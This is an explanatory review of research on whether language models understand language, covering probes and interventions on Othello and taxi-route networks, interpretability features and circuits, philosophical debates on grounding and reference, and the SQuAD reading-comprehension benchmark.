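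They have in mind compact models that include causes. Their example is the progress of astronomy from Ptolemy's epicycles, in which planets move on circles that themselves move on circles, to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity. Newton's model is simpler than Ptolemy's and also explains why the planets move as they do, so one can use it to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Similarly, someone with a causal model of the post knows not only that "stamp" and "letter" often occur together, but also that an unstamped letter may not arrive because nobody has paid for its delivery.

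Mitchell and Krakauer thought in 2022 that language models showed only limited signs of the abilities that such concepts give people. They contrasted causal models with the enormous sets of correlations that language models learn, but left open whether a language model might also form such concepts. Training on correlations doesn't rule this out, since a causal model may be the most efficient way to reproduce those correlations.

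### Probes and interventions

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should settle such questions by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiment alone. The two main tools for this are probes and interventions.

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the network's internal state at that point. A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information off this list. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the answer, such as whether a certain square on a game board is empty. They then train the probe to get the answer from the numbers alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

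**w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of numbers, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up, and gives the answer "yes" if the total is above zero.

If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is present in the network's state. Researchers usually repeat the procedure on an untrained network for comparison, because any network retains some information about the input. They also prefer simple probes, since a complicated one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's state.

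A probe cannot show that the network uses the information, so researchers test this by intervening. They change the numbers so that the probe produces a different result, let the network continue from the altered state, and check whether its output changes to match. Chen and colleagues quote a definition of world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of the real world. Roughly speaking, researchers use probes to look for the structure and interventions to test whether it affects behaviour.

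### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the position from a list of moves requires keeping track of these changes.

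In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model received only lists of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with no board, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. In new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in new games.

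Next they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. They then altered the network's state so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of mismatches per case from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, where mismatches fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions cannot have appeared in the training games, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like a board.

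Only the more complicated probes worked, while linear ones were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The network predicts moves for each player in turn, and it represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A linear probe for black and white was right about 75% of the time, and one for "mine" and "yours" was right up to 99.6% of the time. So a failed probe may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong concept. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a network with a single layer.

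Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. When trained on all the random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, and the models' internal states were very similar. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6%. Mitchell and Krakauer list needing little data as one mark of human understanding, and the models did badly by that standard. After training on 2,000 random games, they still chose illegal moves between 34% and 77% of the time.

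### The taxi network

Legal moves can be a poor guide to what a network has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

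Vafa and colleagues therefore devised stricter tests and tried them on networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with some noise to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose legal turns almost 100% of the time on ordinary routes. In the main test, they took two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. A network with a correct map should always score 1. The networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50.

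Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much better, so they concluded that the network's errors were not just random mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite the network's map as a challenge to the idea that the network understood the streets.

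In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. A probe could reliably read the taxi's position at nearly every intersection. In an intervention they call teleportation, they changed the represented position to a different corner near the destination. In 93% of test cases the network then produced the correct turn for the new corner, which it never did without the change. They also found a "goal compass", a pattern that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

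The network's internal map was accurate, but it sometimes lost track of its position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. On long trips, the signal for the current intersection can weaken until the pattern for another takes over, and the network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Vafa and colleagues had tested it on trips with a median length of 32 moves, while its training routes began nine moves from their destination. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

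The original conclusion is much better supported for the other two networks. In the table, a probe counts as reliable for an intersection if it is right at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Score on the same-corner test | Intersections a probe reads reliably | Streets a probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
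| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, but its internal map was very poor. On a model-based account, the random-walk network understands Manhattan's streets far better, even though its routes are roundabout.

### Inside large language models

Researchers can fully describe an Othello board, so they know what to look for. But a large language model deals with a wide range of subjects and represents far more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so the patterns for different concepts overlap. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that researchers separate these patterns by training a second network to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers can then see what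 a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

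Researchers can also trace how one feature leads to another. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified account, when the model reaches the word "Bridge", it retrieves "Golden Gate" from the words just before. It then combines the two into the feature for the bridge, which activates features for associated facts, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco. The model can use these facts when it processes later words, so it can answer a question about where the bridge is.

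In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed techniques that automatically extract such chains of steps, known as circuits, for a particular prompt. They found circuits for planning the structure of a poem, producing a medical diagnosis and refusing an unsafe request. A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line and compares it with the maximum line length, so the model can detect when the line is about to end. Keller and Eisenmann conclude in their 2026 review that language models have circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning, but say that current methods are far from explaining everything the models do.

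These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only continue familiar strings of words. But researchers extract such circuits for one prompt at a time, so it is less clear how much of a model's everyday output comes from them. Caution is also warranted because GPT-4 solved all of Vafa and colleagues' puzzles about how three people were seated, yet did badly on the equivalent of the same-corner test. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually accepted different further clues after each set.

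### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose three grades of understanding to replace the question of whether a model understands. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they link each grade to a mechanism.

| Grade | What the system connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
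| State-of-the-world | Concepts, to form facts | Links between features, or a state that tracks changes | The Othello network's board |
| Principled | Many facts, under one rule | A circuit that computes the answer | Clock addition |

The example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 hours past a full turn of 113. The network first memorized the sums in its training set and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

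By then it had learned a method. It represented each number as an angle, so that 55 became 55/113 of a full turn, and it added two angles *a* and *b* with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

A sum that goes past a full turn wraps around to the right place automatically. The network scored each possible answer, with angle *c*, by the cosine of *a* + *b* − *c*, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is right. A single circle is imprecise, since 14 would score 0.998 when the answer is 13. The network therefore used circles turning at five different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, for example, 14 would score only 0.44, although 19 would score 0.93.

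The network began as something like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, and became something like EQUATION. It changed only when the researchers penalized large parameters, which favoured a compact method over a memorized table.

These grades make a claim of understanding much easier to check, because they specify what researchers would have to find inside the system. But each grade applies to a system's grasp of a particular target, not to the system as a whole. The clock network reaches the top grade for sums on a 113-hour clock but can't do sums on a 12-hour one. Beckmann and Queloz argue that its circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems generous, since the network can't explain the rule or recognize when the rule doesn't apply, and we would expect a person who understood the rule to do both.

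### Information the system does not use

A successful probe might show only what a researcher can work out from a network's state. Similarly, someone with the right knowledge could detect jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation even if no part of the program represents them, but few people would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

The interventions in the Othello and taxi experiments answer this objection because they changed the output in specific, predictable ways. Other results are less secure. Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from the taxi network very accurately, but they note that they have not shown that the network uses these coordinates. They also cite research from 2026 in which language models formed representations of information in a prompt but sometimes failed to use them. The Golden Gate experiment forced a feature to ten times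 its normal maximum, which shows that the feature can affect what the model says, but not that it normally does.

Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a system to use its internal model implicitly brings part of the ability-based account into the model-based account. It probably does, which is a drawback for the model-based account, but few people would want to credit a system with understanding because it has a model it never uses.

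### Shortcuts beside an accurate model

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, probes sometimes detect the legal moves in an earlier layer of the Othello network than the board, and more often as the game nears its end. So the network does not seem to always work out the board first. They suggest that it has a simpler method for late positions, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal. Changing the represented board still changes the moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler method.

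People do this too. A driver who knows a city well may still take her usual way home without thinking about the map. We credit her with knowing the city because she can find another way when the road is closed. Vafa and colleagues tested the taxi networks in the same way, by forcing random detours. With detours at half of all turns, the random-walk network still completed 97% of its trips with legal turns. The network trained on shortest paths completed only 8% with detours at one turn in ten.

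A system can therefore use a shortcut and still understand, provided it can fall back on its internal model when the shortcut fails. Researchers seldom know which mechanism produced a given answer from a large language model. Even if they find an accurate internal model of some subject, the system's next answer about that subject may come from a different mechanism.

### What a state is about

Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Suppose a network has two states, P and Q, and an operation that gives P when both inputs are P and gives Q otherwise. If P stands for true, the operation is AND. If P stands for false, it is OR, because OR gives false only when both inputs are false. The relations between the states are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which operation it is.

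The Othello network has a similar ambiguity. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so the rules don't determine which of two opposite corners of a real board the network's A1 stands for. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on one kind of data cannot ground its symbols. But the alignment they describe matches one model's states with another's. This is good evidence that the models share a structure, but much weaker evidence that the structure is about a board.

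A defender of conceptual roles can reply that this kind of ambiguity shrinks as the number of relations grows. "True" is also connected with believing, asserting and checking, so swapping it with "false" would disrupt many other relations. This is a good reply for most general words, but it doesn't work for individuals. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex, whom the system has never encountered, is so similar that conversations with her would have produced exactly the same internal state. If we think the system understands only the first Alex, the difference must lie in the system's history.

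*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning through inference need some grounding in interaction with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose view Beckmann and Queloz discuss, think training can help supply what is missing. Training preserves an internal state because it helps with some task, and this gives the state the function of representing a particular thing. The state can then be wrong, for example when it becomes active for something else. This view adds a requirement about causal history to the model-based account. The requirement makes little difference to whether a network understands the rules of Othello, which are the same whichever way round the board is, but it matters a good deal for a name like "Alex", which is used to pick out one person.

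## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A model that has encountered Alex only in text may lack the link that would make its internal states about her and nobody else. But names are an unusually demanding case, and meaning involves more than picking out individuals. Bender and Koller's thesis that a system can't learn meaning from form could therefore be true in several ways. Text may not contain enough information to work out how expressions are related in meaning. Real models may fail to extract that information even if text contains it. Or a model may extract all of it and still produce words that don't refer to anything.

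### What assertions reveal

Critics of the octopus argument had pointed out that programmers' tests reveal much about what code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could infer about meaning from such clues.

An assertion, in their sense, is a statement that two expressions have the same value in a particular place. A programmer who writes `x = 3` may follow it with `assert x == 3`, which stops the program if x is anything else. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a learner that reads enough of them gets evidence about the rest of the code. Ordinary sentences can also work as assertions. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" learns that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

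Merrill and colleagues gave an imaginary learner far more evidence about which expressions have the same value than any text contains. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets a correct answer. It must then give each expression a representation. The learner has emulated the language's meaning if a second program can use two representations to tell, without further questions, whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. This doesn't require the learner to identify the values themselves.

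The learner always succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. Arithmetic with whole numbers has this property. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each equals "2+2", and stops at "4". It also stops at "4" for "3+1", so the two expressions are equal, and strong transparency means they are equal in every context.

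Most languages are not like this. "She" refers to different people in different sentences, and one program may use x for a price while another uses it for a temperature. Merrill and colleagues used a family of small programming languages to prove that assertions can then be insufficient for learning meaning. Each language has a symbol M for a fixed number, possibly infinite, that the learner isn't told. Programs use the function `leq()` to check whether a number *n* is less than M. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` in a way that shows for which values of *n* they match.

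Suppose the learner asks about 1, 10 and 1,000, and they match each time. M could be infinite, in which case they will always match, or it could be 1,001, and they will stop matching when *n* reaches 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to stop at some point, and a finite M could still be larger than any number it has asked about.

The proof is sound, but it is less damaging to language models than it seems. A human programmer who knew the language's rules perfectly would also fail unless she was told what M is. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. The failure also depends on requiring the right answer for every *n*, and we don't require people to be right about infinitely many sentences before we say that they understand English. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find out what it needs in about 20 questions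 by halving the range with each one.

Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect these to be harder than code, partly because what a word like "that" refers to can depend on something outside the text. Context does seem to make meaning harder to learn in practice. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained models only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, and the models learned to compare and evaluate them. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the models did substantially worse.

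### Which sentences follow from which

A year later, William Merrill and different colleagues reached a more hopeful result, this time about entailment. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but might add "One is orange". Which sentences people put together thus depends partly on what the sentences mean, so a good enough predictor of text should reflect this.

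Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this idea into a proof. The simplest version imagines speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let *x* be "John has at least two cats" and *y* be "John has at least one cat". Anyone who believes *x* also believes *y*, so after saying *x* they are exactly as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*:

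*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

Now let *y* be "John has at least three cats". Some speakers believe *x* but not *y*. They may say *x* twice but will never say *x* and then *y*, so *p*(*xy*) is lower than *p*(*xx*). The equation holds exactly when *x* entails *y*.

Real people don't talk like that, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be both informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

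*p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*y*, *y*) / *p*(*y*, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*. The right side compares repeating *y* with stopping after saying it once. A repeated sentence tells the listener nothing new, so if the two sides are equal, *y* tells the listener nothing new after *x* either.

Another theorem needs much weaker assumptions. If every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, then the probabilities of texts determine every relation of meaning. The theorem gives no method for extracting these relations, and there may be no practical one.

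All of this assumes an ideal model whose probabilities exactly match how people write. Estimating those probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly GPT-3's training data, to apply the test to four-word sentences, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A real model therefore has to extrapolate, and in 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models did this well enough.

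Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a version of the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance on several collections of sentence pairs, though far from perfectly, and generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what they have already implied, which should make entailed sentences less probable. But for most kinds of sentence, the models gave entailed sentences a *higher* probability than others. Only a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or", fitted the prediction.

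The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Grice's ideal speakers. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that were entailed by the five before them and found them roughly a hundred times as often as the theory allows. Some were repetitions, such as when a reviewer complained that a beer contained a lemon and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were conclusions, such as when someone listed an oyster bar's faults and then said they were disappointed in the oysters.

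This is good evidence that models learn something about entailment from text. It is weaker evidence that entailment can be recovered from text *alone*, because the researchers used pairs that people had already labelled to find out which test result indicates entailment. A learner without labels would have had the information but might have interpreted it backwards. A few labelled examples could close this small gap.

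### Colours, directions and places

Entailment is a relation between sentences. Colour and location provide a more direct test of whether meaning can be learned from text alone, because researchers can compare a model's representations of them with measurements of something outside language.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and placed them in a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They then tried to predict each sample's position from the representations that BERT, which had been trained only on text, had for the words people used to name it. The representations explained about 76% of the variation, over and above a control in which the colours had been shuffled. Simple counts of which words occur near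 each colour word reached 70% to 72%, so most of the result didn't require BERT.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested six newer, fairly small models on colour descriptions in several languages. The similarities between a model's representations only weakly matched the similarities between the colours, scoring between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match was best in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. Yet in those middle layers, probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people talk about colour more than how colours look.

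That is a reasonable reading, but the low scores don't show that the models lack the information. A representation of "olive oil" has to include food and cooking as well as a greenish yellow, so the colour can be easy to read from it but have little effect on its overall similarity to other representations.

The computer scientists Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran the experiment closest to Michael's story of the octopus coming ashore. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it, they drew small grid worlds out of text characters and showed models what a few direction words meant in them. GPT-3, trained only on text, could then use related words it hadn't been shown, in grids it hadn't seen. It could do this even when the world was rotated, so it wasn't just relying on a memorized link between "north" and the top of the page. It also did well on a similar test with colours. Smaller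 models couldn't generalize like this. So for directions and colours, at least, a large enough model seems to learn most of the structure from text and to need only a few demonstrations to connect that structure to particular grids or colours.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. For sites within New York City it explained only 36%, probably because many of them are obscure.

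A probe could locate places well on a world map even if the model has no such map. If the model represents only which country each place is in, the probe can learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries when training the probe. The error for those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this only weak evidence for a real map, which seems right.

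*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Barenholtz replaced the language model with fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers summarizing which other words each word appears with, and averaged them over the words in a place's name. This method doesn't process context, but it explained 50% to 59% of the variation. The language models did better mostly by getting the country right. Vectors for Wikipedia entries, where places that share a name have separate entries, matched a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

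Barenholtz's result weakens the claim that language models build a map, but it strengthens the claim that text contains information about where places are. Even a crude summary of which words occur together reveals their rough locations, because neighbouring towns share a language, a climate and local institutions, and people mention them together.

The same seems to be true of the sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models unfinished sentences about what lies near a given star or constellation, without mentioning coordinates. In six of the models, the researchers could predict an object's position from the internal states, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees at best, and the positions formed a sphere rather than a flat chart. A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees, so the map is rough. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b,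 had almost no readable map, yet when asked directly it gave coordinates within one degree for over 70% of the objects. As with the Othello network, a failed search may mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

People may leave some things out of text because they seem too obvious to mention. *The Missing Root* (2026) argues that elementary geometry is one of them, since every reader already has a feel for it. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) found some support for this using spatial tasks written entirely in text. Most models managed the basics of a grid but struggled with directions relative to someone inside it and with recognizing 3D shapes from lists of coordinates. The latest frontier models solved the tasks, although they were trained on a great deal besides text. But a small language model trained on examples of the tasks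 came close to the frontier models, which suggests that most models struggled more because people rarely write this kind of geometry down than because text can't convey it.

### The bear prompt after GPT-2

When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with some sticks, its answers were useless. Current chat models answer the question well. They typically say not to run, to back away slowly while facing the bear, to hold the sticks up to look bigger, and to fight back only if the bear attacks. They often add that the best response depends on the species.

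A good answer is limited evidence, because advice about bears is common on the internet and giving it may take little more than recall. A more informative test would change the situation, for example by putting a river between the person and the bear, or by making the sticks three metres long. A model that sensibly revises its advice in such cases is doing more than repeating standard advice. Its success still wouldn't count against Bender and Koller's thesis, which doesn't cover chat models.

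GPT-3 is a better test because it had learned only from predicting text. It gave passable advice after some coaxing, which is weak evidence that it understood the danger. But Bender and Koller offered the bear example as a case that would reveal a lack of understanding in a system trained on form, and it no longer does. Their remaining argument has to be about what the words are connected to, which better advice can't settle.

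### Whether a model's words refer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose wandering leaves a line in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him. Perhaps a model's sentences are likewise not about anything, however sensible they look. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, many critics share Harnad's worry that human readers supply all the meaning.

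Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist who also worked on the entailment studies, think the comparison with the ant is misleading. They rely on a causal theory of reference associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. When these people say "Peano discovered the axioms", they are saying something false about Peano, not something true about Dedekind, because their use of the name goes back through teachers and books to people who knew Peano.

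The text that a model learns from has the same sort of history. People wrote "Peano" in it because of a chain of use that leads back to Peano, and the model writes "Peano" because they did. So the model's word may refer to him, even though the model has never seen or met anyone. The ant's line has no such history. A chain of use also lets people alive today refer to Peano, though none of them has met him, so perception can't be necessary in every case.

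One objection is that joining the chain takes more than receiving a word. Kripke thought that a speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is disputed whether a model intends anything. A photocopier also produces "Peano" because an author wrote it, and the copied word refers to Peano, but the photocopier contributes nothing to that reference. A model does far more with the name than a photocopier, but the causal theory alone doesn't determine how much is enough to join the chain.

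Even if Mandelkern and Linzen's argument shows that a model's words refer, the model would meet one condition for understanding language that critics say it can't meet, but it wouldn't necessarily meet the others. On Kripke's view, referring to someone takes very little knowledge. A student who has picked up nothing but the name can ask who Peano was, though we wouldn't say that she understands much about him.

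In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's internal states, rather than its words, could be about anything without our interpreting them. These states are lists of numbers, or vectors. They distinguish five things called grounding, including links to perception and action, shared understanding between speakers, and relations among words. They argue that only referential grounding, the ability to pick out things in the world, matters for this problem. On their view, a state has referential grounding if it carries information about something and training has preserved the state for that reason.

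They argue that training on people's preferences can meet these conditions. If raters prefer true answers about Paris, training will tend to keep the states that track facts about Paris, and tracking Paris then becomes their function. Training on prediction alone might also meet the conditions in narrow domains, such as a board game where tracking the position is the best way to predict the next move. But raters reward what *seems* true to them, so a critic could say that the states' function is to track raters' opinions. Those opinions match the facts in most everyday cases, and it is hard to say what would decide between the two interpretations.

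Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give the most detailed recent reply in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the first, a person interprets what others have written and can also look at the world directly. On the second, someone writes a prompt, a model turns it into a string of tokens, and a person interprets the string. The second route has no step where the model experiences the world. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already connected to things. On their account, models inherit this connection without having it themselves.

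They apply this to Coelho Mollo and Millière too. Even if a model's state tracks Paris, they say, it does so only through text written by people who had their own connections to Paris. They also reject Gubelmann's suggestion that models take part in the norms of language. When Alice says that Paris is the capital of France, others can ask her to justify it and hold her responsible if she is wrong. They argue that adjusting a model's parameters after a low rating is not the same as giving it a reason.

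The point about responsibility is strong, at least for anyone who thinks that asserting something means taking on a commitment. The point about inheritance is weaker. When Floridi and colleagues list the ways in which a person connects "Paris" with the city, they include reading documents by other people who have such connections. If reading can establish a connection for a person who has never been to France, they need to explain why it can't for a model. They could answer that the person has seen other cities and can build on that. But then the model lacks only some direct experience to start from, and there is nothing wrong with inheriting the rest. The mathematics doesn't help decide this, because it assumes that the model's route lacks the arrow for experience.

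### Systems that learn from more than text

Few people still use the kind of system that Bender and Koller's thesis covers. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the term "language model" now often covers systems that process images and commands as well as text. It describes agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to them. Under Bender and Koller's argument, each of these additions needs a separate assessment.

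A model trained on captioned pictures gets both the word "dog" and something that corresponds to it, which supplies the link missing from Bender and Koller's photograph test. Graded programming problems do something similar for their Java example. If a grader runs the model's code and scores the results, training gives the model information about what its code does. An agent with tools can go further, because it can delete a file and then check that the file is gone. Bender and Koller included computer file systems among the things language connects to, so by their own definition an agent's use of "delete" can be connected to something outside language.

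Even so, newer systems may not understand everything they talk about. A model can be connected directly to files but to grief or the taste of lemons only through what people have written. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) allowed for such differences. Its section on understanding stressed that training determines what information a model gets about the world, and concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature.

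Some critics think the additions still aren't enough. Floridi and colleagues argue that a photograph is another representation that people make with a device, so a model that matches "Paris" with pixels has only linked two kinds of representation. They treat tool outputs as more content to consult, and say that even a robot processes sensor data without experiencing anything. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues found that models learn to use cues from a scene to predict the matching word, and that identifiable parts of the network do this. Disabling some of those parts made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues accept the finding but call the mechanism a more complex way of getting around the problem.

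Unless experience is what matters, this reply would also rule out people. Human eyes turn light into signals too, and the brain receives only signals. If signals from a camera can't connect a system to the world because they are representations, it is hard to see how signals from a retina can. Floridi and colleagues would say that people have "experiential access" as well as signals. That position is coherent, but it makes the objection a version of the experience requirement, so no camera, robot or test score could answer it.

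A more practical criticism is that the new information may not teach models much. Floridi and colleagues cite work by Jones, Bergen and Trott, who found that models trained on images differ from people in how they judge what one can do with an object. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that exposure to images didn't give models an understanding of 3D space that they could use in text. *The Missing Root* makes a similar criticism, pointing out that blind people and people who can't form mental images can still have an excellent grasp of space. It attributes this to a sense of surfaces, positions and movements, and proposes building that sense into models directly instead of giving them more pictures. Unlike the demand for experience, this criticism leads to a prediction: models with such a sense should do better on spatial problems than models that are only given more images.

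## What high test scores show about understanding

Since about 2016, most claims that machines understand language, or understand it better than people do, have rested on benchmark scores. Supporters and critics of these claims usually accept the scores, but they disagree about how much a score on a "reading comprehension" test shows about comprehension.

### The reading test that machines passed in 2018

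*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a reading test built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one, producing 107,785 questions in total. A system receives the paragraph and a question, and has to pick out the stretch of text that answers it. One paragraph includes the sentence "The main forms of precipitation include drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". The question asks for another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and the answer is "graupel".

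To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues had other workers answer the same questions, at a recommended speed of five questions in two minutes. They then treated one worker's answer to each question as the human entry and marked it against the others. Under the stricter of their two measures, exact match, an answer counts only if it consists of the same words. Suppose one worker highlights "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". They agree about the answer, but the exact match score is zero. The other measure, F1, gives credit for overlap. Both words of the short answer occur in the long one, so its precision is 1, and it covers two of the long answer's four words (the scoring ignores "the"), so its recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two:

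F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and they lost most of their marks through disagreements about where an answer begins and ends. The human baseline therefore mainly measured how often hurried workers highlighted the same words. It also depended on the method. On one part of the data, Rajpurkar and colleagues put human F1 at 90.5%, while *NewsQA* (2016) reported 80.7% using a different procedure. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, about 13 points below the first human score and 3 below the second.

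In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored 82.650% and 82.440% on exact match, above the human score of 82.304% on the version of the test then in use. Alibaba's lead over the human score was about a dozen questions out of roughly ten thousand, and people were still more than two points ahead on F1.

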